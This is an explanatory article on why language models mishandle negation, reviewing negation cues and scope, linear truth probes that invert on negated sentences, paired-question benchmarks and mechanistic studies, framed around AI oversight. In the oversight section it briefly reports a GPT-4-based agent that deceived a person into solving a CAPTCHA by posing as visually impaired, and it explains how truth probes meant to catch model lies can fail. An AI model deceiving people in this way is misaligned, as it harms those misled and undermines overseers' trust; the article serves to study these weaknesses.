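# Negation as a weak point in language models, truth detection and oversight

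## What negation is and where oversight relies on it

Negation is how a language denies something, in English most often with the word "not". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle it unreliably. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model will often answer "Madrid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which uses this example, found that when a question was negated, eight recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of the cases they had first got right. Getting a capital wrong does little harm, but the same weakness is a problem for people who try to supervise AI systems, because several of their methods work only if a model handles "not" correctly.

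### Cues, scope and polarity

A negation cue is a word or part of a word that negates. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compiled 214 English cues and sorted them by form. Most of them (167) are affixal, meaning that a prefix or suffix carries the negation, as in "unable" or "careless". Another 36 are single words such as "not", "without" and "forbid", and 11 are phrases such as "no longer". According to earlier counts that Tan and Blanco cite, negation appears in more than a quarter of the sentences in English books and conversation, and in about 9% of those on Wikipedia. Cues can't be identified by spelling alone, since "atypical" and "attention" both begin with "a" but the letter negates only in "atypical".

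The scope of a negation cue is the part of the sentence it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Negation* (2015) gives the example "She didn't marry him because he's poor", which has two readings that differ only in scope. If the negation covers only the marrying, she didn't marry him, and his poverty is the reason. If it also covers the reason, she may have married him, but not because he's poor.

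Polarity is whether a sentence is affirmative ("Paris is in France") or negated ("Paris is not in France"). It depends on the wording, not on whether the sentence is true. Affixes can make polarity hard to classify. The logician Gottlob Frege compared "Christ is immortal" with "Christ lives forever" and asked which thought was negative. According to Tan and Blanco, most earlier attempts to improve how models handle negation covered only "not", "n't" and "never".

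Logicians also distinguish between two kinds of opposite. Two sentences are contradictories when exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts, as with "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise". They are contraries when they cannot both be true but may both be false. "Chris is happy" and "Chris is unhappy" are contraries, because Chris may be neither. Sentence negation, in which "not" attaches to the main verb and negates the whole claim, normally produces a contradictory. Affixal negation, such as the "un-" in "unhappy", often produces a contrary. An unhappy person is therefore not happy, but a person who is not happy need not be unhappy, and a person who is not unhappy need not be happy.

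Changing a content word also makes a contrary. "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is in Peru" are both contraries of "Paris is in France". A sentence can have any number of contraries but only one contradictory, apart from differences in phrasing. Ordinary usage blurs the distinction between the two. "I don't like him" literally denies liking, but most listeners take it to mean dislike. If a method assumes that exactly one of two sentences is true, that assumption fails when the sentences are merely contraries, because both can be false.

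### How a model represents a sentence

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cuts follow the statistics of text rather than grammar. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, ran 2,089 words with negative affixes through the tokenizers of several models. Even the best tokenizer kept the affix as a separate piece in only about 75% of cases. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", so the prefix "anti" does not get its own token. The models could still generally tell that such words were negative, probably because they had learned the words themselves. On invented words such as "dis-roagly", their accuracy with negative affixes was fairly low even though the affix stayed intact, and most of the errors were on affixes whose meaning depends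 on the word they join.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model revises in turn. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each one. To produce text, the model converts the numbers from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

Within each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) illustrate this with the word "bank". On its own, the word suggests money, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier in the text, attention heads draw on them and shift the activations for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning. Because information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones,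 only the last token of a sentence, usually the full stop, can have activations that reflect the whole sentence. Researchers who study how a model represents a whole statement therefore generally read the activations there. The word "not" comes several tokens earlier, so it affects those activations only to the extent that attention heads have carried its influence forward.

A list of 4,096 numbers can also be thought of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. On a widely used hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz set out, models encode many properties as directions in this space: a text about cats would lie far along a "furriness" direction. If truth has a direction too, a simple tool should be able to find it. That tool is the linear probe. A researcher records activations for many sentences already labelled true or false, then fits one weight per number so that a weighted sum comes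 out high for the true sentences and low for the false ones:

score = w · (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and w is the list of weights. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses probes of this form and calls w the truth direction at the probed layer. Fitting a probe does not change the model.

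### Scoring a probe, and what a very low score means

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

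A probe that has picked up nothing has an AUROC near 0.5, just as someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets about half of them right. The chance of getting only ten right out of a hundred this way is less than one in a quadrillion. A result that far below half means the probe is responding to something real that is inversely related to the right answer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports such a case in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing the sign of every score would turn that 0.079 into 0.921.

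Inversion is in one way better than failure at 0.5, because the information can still be recovered. In use it can be worse, because someone who trusts an inverted detector will consistently accept false statements and reject true ones. Correcting it also requires knowing which statements to flip, since flipping all of them would ruin the results on affirmative sentences.

### Four sentences about Paris

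Four short sentences are enough to show how a detector can be right on one polarity and backwards on the other.

| Sentence | True? | Negated? | Truth XOR polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | yes | no |

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical operation that outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is "yes". Each of the last three columns splits the four sentences into two pairs. Truth pairs the first sentence with the fourth, polarity pairs it with the second, and XOR pairs it with the third. These are the only three ways to split four sentences into pairs. Any two of these columns agree on exactly two of the four rows, so knowing a sentence's value in one column doesn't help you guess its value in another.

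The XOR column records whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring "not", so it is "yes" whenever the sentence mentions France and "no" whenever it mentions Australia. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that models may represent something similar, which they call "close association", as between Beijing and China. Such a feature would follow truth on affirmative sentences and falsehood on negated ones. They directly measured a related quantity, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement as a piece of text. The correlation between probability and truth was 0.85 for statements placing cities in countries, and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated France the most probable country.

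In the top two rows of the table, the truth column and the XOR column are identical, because polarity is "no" in both rows and XOR with a constant "no" changes nothing. The same holds for any set of affirmative sentences, whatever its size or topic. A researcher who trains a probe only on affirmative sentences may want it to find truth, but the labels fit "city and country belong together" equally well, and more affirmative sentences cannot separate the two.

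Suppose the probe's score is aT + bX, where T is truth (+1 for true, −1 for false), X is the XOR column coded the same way, and a and b are both positive. On affirmative sentences X equals T, so the score is (a + b)T and the probe ranks true above false whatever the values of a and b. On negated sentences X equals −T, so the score is (a − b)T. The probe still ranks true above false if a is larger, but if b is larger it ranks every false negated sentence above every true one, which is nearly what Poulis and colleagues saw in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Training on affirmative sentences favours a large a + b but does not constrain a − b.

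Negated sentences remove this ambiguity, so an experiment on polarity needs all four forms of each fact, as in Vicidomini's design. The XOR column also helps interpret later work. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described two directions in models' activations, one that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements and one that reverses under negation. Kretschmar pointed out in a forum comment that the second corresponds to the XOR of "is true" and "is negated".

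### Where oversight relies on negation

Oversight of an AI system means checking what it has learned, what it tells people and what it does, often when nobody can easily verify its answers. It depends on handling negation correctly in at least three places. The first is truth probes, which researchers would like to use to catch a model stating something that its own activations mark as false. Marks and Tegmark mention an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by posing as a human with impaired vision. Such a lie can also take the form "I am not a robot", which a probe that works only on affirmative sentences could miss. The second is contrast pairs, which are two texts built so that exactly one is true, most simply a statement and its denial. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a probe on such pairs without labels for which text is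 true. When the pairs use denials, CCS therefore relies on "not" to make the two texts opposites. The third is written prohibitions, such as "Do not reveal the customer's address" or "Never delete files without asking", which developers and users give models as rules. These rules have to name what they forbid, so a model that fails to register the negation may treat the rule as an instruction to do the forbidden thing.

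## Errors on negated questions and inferences

Researchers have tested language models on negation since at least 2019, first on sentence completion and later on questions, inferences and statements to check. Models have improved a great deal since then, but several 2026 models still often give the same answer to a question and its negated form.

### Early findings

In 2019, researchers commonly tested which facts a language model had learned by giving it a sentence with a gap and checking which words it ranked highest. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to such sentences and compared the rankings with and without it. They tested 42,867 negated sentences on five models, including two sizes of BERT, which Google built to fill in missing words. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot"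 with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the group of facts where it did worst, its top choice stayed the same under negation about 54% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older model, reached 89%.

For dates of birth, negation almost always changed BERT's first choice, but sentences about when someone was not born are rare, and the predictions were often nonsense. In general, Kassner and Schütze thought the models were ignoring the negation and choosing words that tend to occur with the subject, such as "religious" with "Quran". This resembles the XOR column in the table of Paris sentences. In *What BERT is not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger also found that BERT disregarded negation, using tests from psycholinguistics in two sets of only 72 and 16 sentences.

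Tests of entailment had a different problem. The standard datasets give a model two sentences and ask whether the first entails the second (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add a word like "not" or "nobody". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) showed that negation words had become a clue to the label "contradiction". A model could often exploit such clues without reading the first sentence, so a good score on these datasets is weak evidence that it understands negation.

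Later datasets include items on which this shortcut fails. One item pairs "They watched me constantly for weeks" with "They did not leave me on my own for weeks". The second sentence contains "not" but follows from the first. The item comes from NegNLI, one of six benchmarks that *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) used to test GPT-style models, which generate text one token at a time. Most were open models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the paper also tested GPT-3, with 175 billion, and two models trained further to follow instructions.

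Larger versions of the open model GPT-Neo gave wrong completions to negated prompts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" more often than smaller versions did. The error rate was low for all of them, but it rose sharply when the prompt first gave the affirmative sentence, because the models tended to repeat what they had just read. The GPT-Neo models were no better than guessing at telling antonyms from synonyms, with about half their answers right, whereas BERT reached 92.5% in an earlier study that trained it for that task. The models did worse than chance on most of the entailment tests. Only a model trained to follow instructions did better, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in understanding the task.

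### A benchmark of paired questions

Yoon and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 made of pairs of prompts that differ only in the negation. Its questions come from six existing datasets. Those from PopQA and RippleEdits are about facts, those from PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over invented people and places, and those from GQA and PTR are about images. Each original question has up to four negated versions, made with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" becomes "What is by no means the capital of India?" About half of the 105,048 pairs left after filtering form the test set.

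Scoring has three steps, and each applies only to cases that passed the one before. The first is to check whether the model answered the original question correctly, the second whether its answer changed in meaning when the question was negated, and the third whether the new answer is still of the right kind, such as a city when the question calls for a city. "Paris" is a good answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", while "Madrid" fails the second step and "purple" fails the third.

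GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did the grading. It was also one of the eight models tested, so its reliability as a grader matters. Three of the researchers also graded 240 of Gemma 3-12B's examples. Their majority judgment on whether Gemma had repeated its answer matched Luna's in 98% of the cases that reached that step.

| Model | Original question right (%) | Answer changed under negation (%) | Changed answer of the right kind (%) |
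|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

These are averages over the six datasets, except for Llama and OLMo, whose averages cover only the four without images. Subtracting the third column from 100 gives the rate at which a model repeated its original answer, which was 37% for Gemma 3-27B, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama 3.1-8B. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, so the usual error is to repeat the forbidden answer rather than to say something irrelevant.

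Within the Gemma family, larger models did better, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues found for GPT-Neo. But being larger or commercial didn't guarantee a higher score, since the open-weight 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored slightly above Claude Sonnet 5 and well above GPT-5.6 Luna. Comparisons between models are approximate because each model's second score covers only the questions it first got right, which differ between models.

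Results also varied by dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 74% of the GQA image questions but only 35% of the SynthWorlds questions, and no model exceeded 43% on SynthWorlds. A typical SynthWorlds question is "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?", where Thorne is invented and the prompt supplies the documents needed to answer. Models therefore repeat answers they have just worked out from a text, as well as facts they learned in training.

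The scores may even overstate the models' performance, because the third step doesn't check whether the new answer is correct. Suppose a person has two occupations, and the model is asked which occupation the person does not have. If it names the second one, the answer has changed and is of the right kind, but it's wrong. Yoon and colleagues prevented this for PhantomWiki by keeping only questions with a single correct answer.

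### Confidence and negation bias

Yoon and colleagues found that, on average across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. By contrast, a person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain will find it easy to name a city that isn't. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its original answer. The link was stronger in some models than in others.

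The researchers propose that "not" lowers the score of the original answer and raises the scores of others of the same kind, and the model gives whichever answer ends up with the highest score. On this account, the model doesn't use the original answer to work out what to exclude. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 2 points on the plain question, and "not" shifts the balance 4 points towards "Paris". The model then says "Paris". If "Madrid" had led by 6 points, the same shift would have left it 2 points ahead, and the model would have repeated it. This account is only partly confirmed. The researchers checked four of the models and found no evidence that these retrieved the original answer more strongly in the cases that failed.

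The models also systematically preferred particular answers when a question was negated, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. For example, a model that always answered "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of a given country would be right about Spain, Italy and Japan, and wrong only about France. Such a habit raises a model's score without the model having to work out which answer the question rules out.

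To measure the effect, the researchers found each model's most frequent answer to each type of negated question, then compared cases where the original answer matched it with cases where it didn't. In Gemma 3-12B, the answer changed 34% of the time when the two matched and 53% when they didn't. The rate was lower for matching cases in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset. Part of this gap may come from the method, since a model that often repeats an original answer can make it the most frequent negated answer. Measurements inside the models separately support the idea, showing that negation pushed them towards much the same candidates whatever the original answer was.

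### Are the questions too odd?

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer "Madrid", which is correct for the question the user probably meant to ask. The benchmark would then score a helpful answer as an error.

The checks on the questions don't rule this out. Yoon and colleagues began with 126,756 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether each negated question was grammatical, whether it was clear what the negation applied to, and whether it negated the whole of the original question. About 17% of the pairs failed at least one test, nearly always the third. Most of those failures involved "never", which adds a meaning about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to cover all of history. Three of the researchers also judged 240 examples by hand. All three agreed on grammar and clarity in about 99% of cases,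 but on the third test in only 77%.

None of these tests checked whether a question sounds natural, and the judge was instructed not to fail a question "merely because it is unusual in ordinary conversation". The paper gives no figures for how people would answer the questions, so it's unclear how often a human reader would make the same repair.

Other results in the paper suggest that repair isn't the whole explanation. The RippleEdits items are statements to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where the original answer was "association football player". They contain no question to reinterpret, and repeating the original answer produces a false sentence. If repair were the main cause, models should do better on these items than on the PopQA questions, which are also about facts, but all eight did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the two datasets contain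 different facts, but it is some evidence against repair. The internal changes that negation normally causes also appeared in the failed cases, only weaker, so the models seem more likely to have failed at negating than to have deliberately ignored the word.

### Whether reasoning first would help

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice the "not" and correct themselves. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether the models they tested could write out their reasoning. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different task, in which models were given sets of rules containing "not" and told how to interpret the word.

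The interpretation matters when rules refer to each other in a circle. Suppose that Ann is on duty if Ben is not, and Ben is on duty if Ann is not. Two outcomes fit these rules: Ann alone is on duty, or Ben alone is. Under one reading, a claim needs to hold in only one consistent outcome, so the answer to whether Ann is on duty is yes. Under a second, it has to hold in every consistent outcome, so the answer is no. A third reading allows "undetermined" as a value, and that is the answer here. The fourth reading in the study treats a claim as false when every attempt to prove it fails, but with rules like these the attempt never ends.

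In the main test, on 120 sets of rules, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, answered every item correctly under all four readings. A check of their written reasoning found no conclusion that contradicted the correct one. Three open models did much worse. The best scored between 59 and 74%, depending on the reading, and each of the three changed its answer on more than half of the items when the researchers reordered the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 1% of the items and got 99.7% of the reordered versions right.

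Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer to 40% of the negated questions in one study but made almost no errors on the rule sets in the other, so it can process "not" correctly in some conditions. The studies differ in too many ways to show which condition matters. With the rule sets, the prompt explained what "not" meant, the model worked through the steps in writing, and it had no well-known fact like "Madrid" to repeat instead of the right answer. Giving a model the same negated questions with and without written reasoning would directly test whether the reasoning matters.

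Neither study covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the range of 37 to 71% may not hold for the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Scope, entailment and reading comprehension

Answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires little more than noticing the "not". Most negated sentences also require the reader to work out the negation's scope, the words it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests these two abilities separately, asking models first to identify the negation cue in a sentence and then to mark its scope.

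NaN-NLI, one of the benchmarks in the 2023 study of GPT-style models, consists of 258 entailment items where the scope of negation is easy to get wrong. One of its phrases is "Not the first time that they pulled that off". Suppose a model has to say whether "They pulled that off" is then true, false or neither. The right answer is "true", because "not" applies only to "the first time", so they succeeded and had done so before. A model will answer "false" if it applies "not" to the whole phrase, or if it has learned to link negation words with contradiction.

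A "not" can also move without changing what is true. Another NaN-NLI item pairs "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" with "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had". In the first sentence "not" applies to "all", and in the second it applies to the verb, but the second sentence still follows from the first. To recognize this inference, a model has to combine the scope of the negation with the meaning of "all" and "some".

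Negation also reverses the direction of some inferences. If a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal. If he doesn't own a dog, he may still own another mammal, such as a cat, but if he owns no mammal, he owns no dog. The benchmark MoNLI tests this with sentences that differ in a single noun. A model that has learned that dogs are mammals but doesn't account for negation will get the affirmative items right and the negated ones wrong.

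CondaQA, a reading comprehension dataset, checks whether a model's answers follow changes in a passage. It groups versions of a passage: one paraphrases the negated statement, another changes the scope of the negation, and another makes the statement affirmative. A model passes a group only if it answers correctly for every version, and the share of groups it passes is called group consistency. According to scores that Tan and Blanco cite, a large version of BERT trained for the task got 46% of single questions right but passed only 2% of the groups. A stronger model of that period, UnifiedQA, got 67% of questions right and passed 30% of groups.

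BERT's consistency depended on the type of change. It was 44% between the original passage and the paraphrase, where the right answers stay the same, but fell to 15% when the scope changed and to 12% when the statement became affirmative. A model that ignores negation would show much the same pattern, because its answers would stay the same even when the right answers changed. The models tested are older and much smaller than today's chatbots, so the more lasting lesson is that groups of matched questions can reveal a problem that accuracy on single questions can hide.

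### Checking negated statements

Developers increasingly use language models to check other models' text, including for hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the facts or the source material. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tests whether models can still detect hallucinations when the statement contains "not".

The researchers took examples from three existing datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert one "not" into each statement so that its label flipped. For example, adding "not" to a true claim about a football club makes it false. They ran GPT-4o three more times to check the results and kept only the examples that all three runs accepted. They then read through the remaining 1,950 themselves and corrected a small number. These are ordinary statements, unlike "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the objection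 about odd questions applies much less here.

The tests covered four small open models. In question answering, Llama-3-8B judged 77% of the original statements correctly but only 55% of the negated ones. On dialogue replies, its accuracy fell from 78% to 45%, which is worse than guessing. Across all tests, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did worse on the negated statements in 17 of 18 comparisons.

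The models mostly erred by calling true negated statements hallucinations. In the largest of the three datasets, the four models accepted about 75% fewer true statements after negation (340, down from 1,350) and rejected 21% more false ones. A checker with this bias would catch more false denials, but only because it rejects most denials. If a medical chatbot correctly wrote that two drugs do not interact, the checker would probably flag the sentence as an error.

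Asking the models to explain their reasoning before they gave a verdict made no consistent difference. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B got 51% of the negated statements in the largest dataset right, with or without reasoning. Qwen3-4B improved from 42% to 53% on the same dataset, but hardly at all on another. Written reasoning is therefore not enough by itself to fix errors on negation. This doesn't contradict Claude Sonnet 5's near-perfect scores on the rule sets, because the models tested here are far weaker.

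### "Incorrect" against "not correct"

The tests so far mostly use syntactic negation (a separate word such as "not") rather than affixal negation (a prefix or suffix, as in "incorrect"). Seo and colleagues replaced some of their negated statements with ones that used affixes ("impossible", "useless") or indirect wording ("hardly", "fails to"), 5% for each type. Question-answering scores fell for three of the four models, and dialogue scores rose for the same three. Because the study changed so few statements and mixed two kinds of replacement, the results don't show whether affixes are easier or harder than "not".

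Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short inferences involving words like "probably" and "might", and asked about the conclusions in different ways. For example, if Ann must be at the party, then she is probably there, so the right answer to "Is it incorrect that Ann is probably there?" is "no". "No" is also the benchmark's correct answer when the question begins "Is it not correct that". The researchers switched off written reasoning where they could, so the results mostly show what the models answer immediately.

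On average, the models got 52% right with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% with "not correct" or "not valid", and 25 of the 29 models did better with the prefix. The gap was widest in some of the strongest models. One explanation is that "not" is harder to process. Another, suggested by Hasan and colleagues, is that in everyday English a question such as "Is it not correct that Ann is there?" often invites agreement, as "Isn't Ann there?" does. Someone who believes she is there will say yes, which the benchmark marks as wrong.

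The scores provide a way to test this. If a model consistently took the "not" questions as invitations to agree, reversing the marking should bring its score close to the one it gets with the prefix. The last column reverses the marking by subtracting the score for "not" from 100, which works because the five models below almost always answered these yes-or-no questions with yes or no.

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | "Not correct" or "not valid" (%) | The same answers, marked in reverse (%) |
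|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 72.3 | 42.6 | 57.4 |

For the two Claude models, the reversed score is within 4 points of the score with the prefix, and for Gemma 4-12B it is higher. These three models seem to have understood the inferences about equally well in both forms and to have read the "not" questions as requests for agreement. Gemma 4-31B and GPT-oss-20B don't fit this explanation, because their scores are poor whichever way the answers are marked. They either switched between the two readings or lost track of the negation.

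The wording of the question also matters in other ways. "Does it not follow that" had the lowest average accuracy of the negated forms in the main test, at 29%. It sounds like an invitation to agree, but so does "Is it not probable that", which averaged 57%, about the same as "Is it incorrect that". Taking the question as an invitation to agree is therefore only part of the explanation for the low accuracy.

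Many models also tend to give the same answer to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. The smallest Qwen3 model got 55% right overall by saying yes nearly every time. To expose this bias, Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and kept the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% by that measure. Leaving out the negated questions raised that count only to 10, so much of the apparent trouble with negation in a yes-or-no test may be a general preference for one answer.

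## How a language model computes a negated meaning

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the word "not" may have had no effect on the model's internal computation, or an effect too weak to change the answer. Two 2026 studies of small open models found that "not" does have an internal effect and traced it from the word to the output. They give different explanations for why the answer is so often the same as it would be without "not".

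### Suppression and construction

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) contrast negation with the simpler way models recall facts. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model can add up the separate contributions of the words. "Colosseum" makes words connected with Rome more likely, "country" makes names of countries more likely, and both make "Italy" more likely. Adding up doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" makes "frog" more likely, and "not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely because it can apply to anything, so the model has to combine the two words.

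A language model could compute a negated meaning by suppression or by construction. Under suppression, the model raises the scores of words for animals in general and then lowers the scores of words for amphibians, which doesn't require it to represent "not an amphibian". Under construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of "dog", "mammal" and other suitable words.

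Earlier research had mostly found suppression. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to list three cities in a country without repeating any. The models' MLPs (blocks of artificial neurons that process each token's activations separately) raised the scores of all three cities at every step, including those already on the list. Attention heads in late layers then lowered the scores of the cities already named, and the MLPs strengthened that effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that lower a word's score when the word appears in the text and earlier heads predict it. When the researchers replaced the earlier heads' prediction with unrelated activations, the suppressing heads no longer singled that word out.

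In both cases the suppressed word was already in the text. The amphibian prompt contains "amphibian" but not the wrong answer, "frog", so suppression would have to spread from the name of a class to its members.

### Sensitive to "not", but still wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double the number, and put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 entries. Each entry has a negated prompt, such as the one about amphibians, and an affirmative one, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". The two prompts have different right answers, here "dog" and "frog". The researchers tested six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each had about 7 billion parameters.

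Each model was scored by comparing the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. A model answers the negated prompt correctly if "dog" has the higher logit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Affirmative prompts right (%) | Negated prompts right (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated prompts right with late attention blocked (%) | Blocked from layer |
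|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The models got 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts right but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Their sensitivity, however, was above 95%. Sensitivity measures whether negation moves the scores in the right direction. For a prompt P, let

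D(P) = logit of "dog" after P − logit of "frog" after P

Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

D(negated prompt) > D(affirmative prompt)

Suppose "frog" is 8 points ahead of "dog" after the affirmative prompt and 3 points ahead after the negated one. D rises from −8 to −3, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" is still ahead, so the answer to the negated prompt is wrong. If every pair looked like this, sensitivity would be 100% and accuracy on negated prompts would be 0%.

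Sensitivity is a generous measure because it counts a shift of a hundredth of a point as much as a shift of ten. The affirmative prompts also contain "indeed", which could itself push a model towards "frog" and account for part of the difference. But the shift does depend on the meaning of the answers. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with randomly chosen words, fewer than 1 in 500 attempts gave an average shift as large as the original.

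The training history of OLMo-2 suggests that an accuracy near 50% on negated prompts is not the result of guessing. Its accuracy on these prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off, whereas a model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%. Although OLMo-2 was sensitive to negation from an early stage, its accuracy probably fell because it learned to link "amphibian" with "frog" before its response to "not" was strong enough to break the link.

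*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dip across models of different sizes. Accuracy on plain questions improved steadily with size, but the ability to tell a negated question from a plain one stayed low until a certain size, then rose steeply. Below that size, a model gives the same answer to both questions, so the more facts it knows, the more negated questions it gets wrong. Knowing more facts helps once the model is large enough to tell the two apart. This may explain why larger GPT-Neo models made more errors on negated prompts than smaller ones, whereas larger Gemma 3 models made fewer.

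### From "not" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues then traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. "Amphibian" comes after "not" in the prompt, so attention heads can carry information about "not" to it. To find out when they do, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect negation from the activations at "amphibian". By layer 4, it was almost always right. The activations at this point look roughly like those for "amphibian" without negation, plus a constant for "not". Adding this constant isn't enough to produce "dog", because the model would add the same one to "gas" or "Asia".

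The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the negation has to reach that token. To find the heads that carry it, the researchers ran the negated prompt but replaced the output of the heads in a few neighbouring layers with their output for the affirmative prompt. If the preferred answer flips from "dog" to "frog", those heads carry the negation. In a separate test, they blocked the heads instead of replacing their output. Both tests pointed to heads around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers.

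Zhou and colleagues examined what these heads contribute using the logit lens, which converts the output of an intermediate component directly into scores for words, as if the model ended there. The heads' output favoured "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean", as construction predicts. The heads also lowered the scores of some words related to the excluded idea, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe, which is what suppression predicts.

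To compare the two mechanisms at scale, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the ten most favoured words at each of nine middle layers. It found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the excluded idea, in more than 80% of prompts. It also found a word related to Y among those the heads lowered most in more than 30% of prompts. Both rates peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is the more important.

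The evidence for construction is good, but these percentages don't measure how much each mechanism contributes. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "in Asia", so a match for construction is easier to find. The annotating model could also search up to 90 words per prompt for a match. The same count on affirmative prompts would show how many matches arise by chance.

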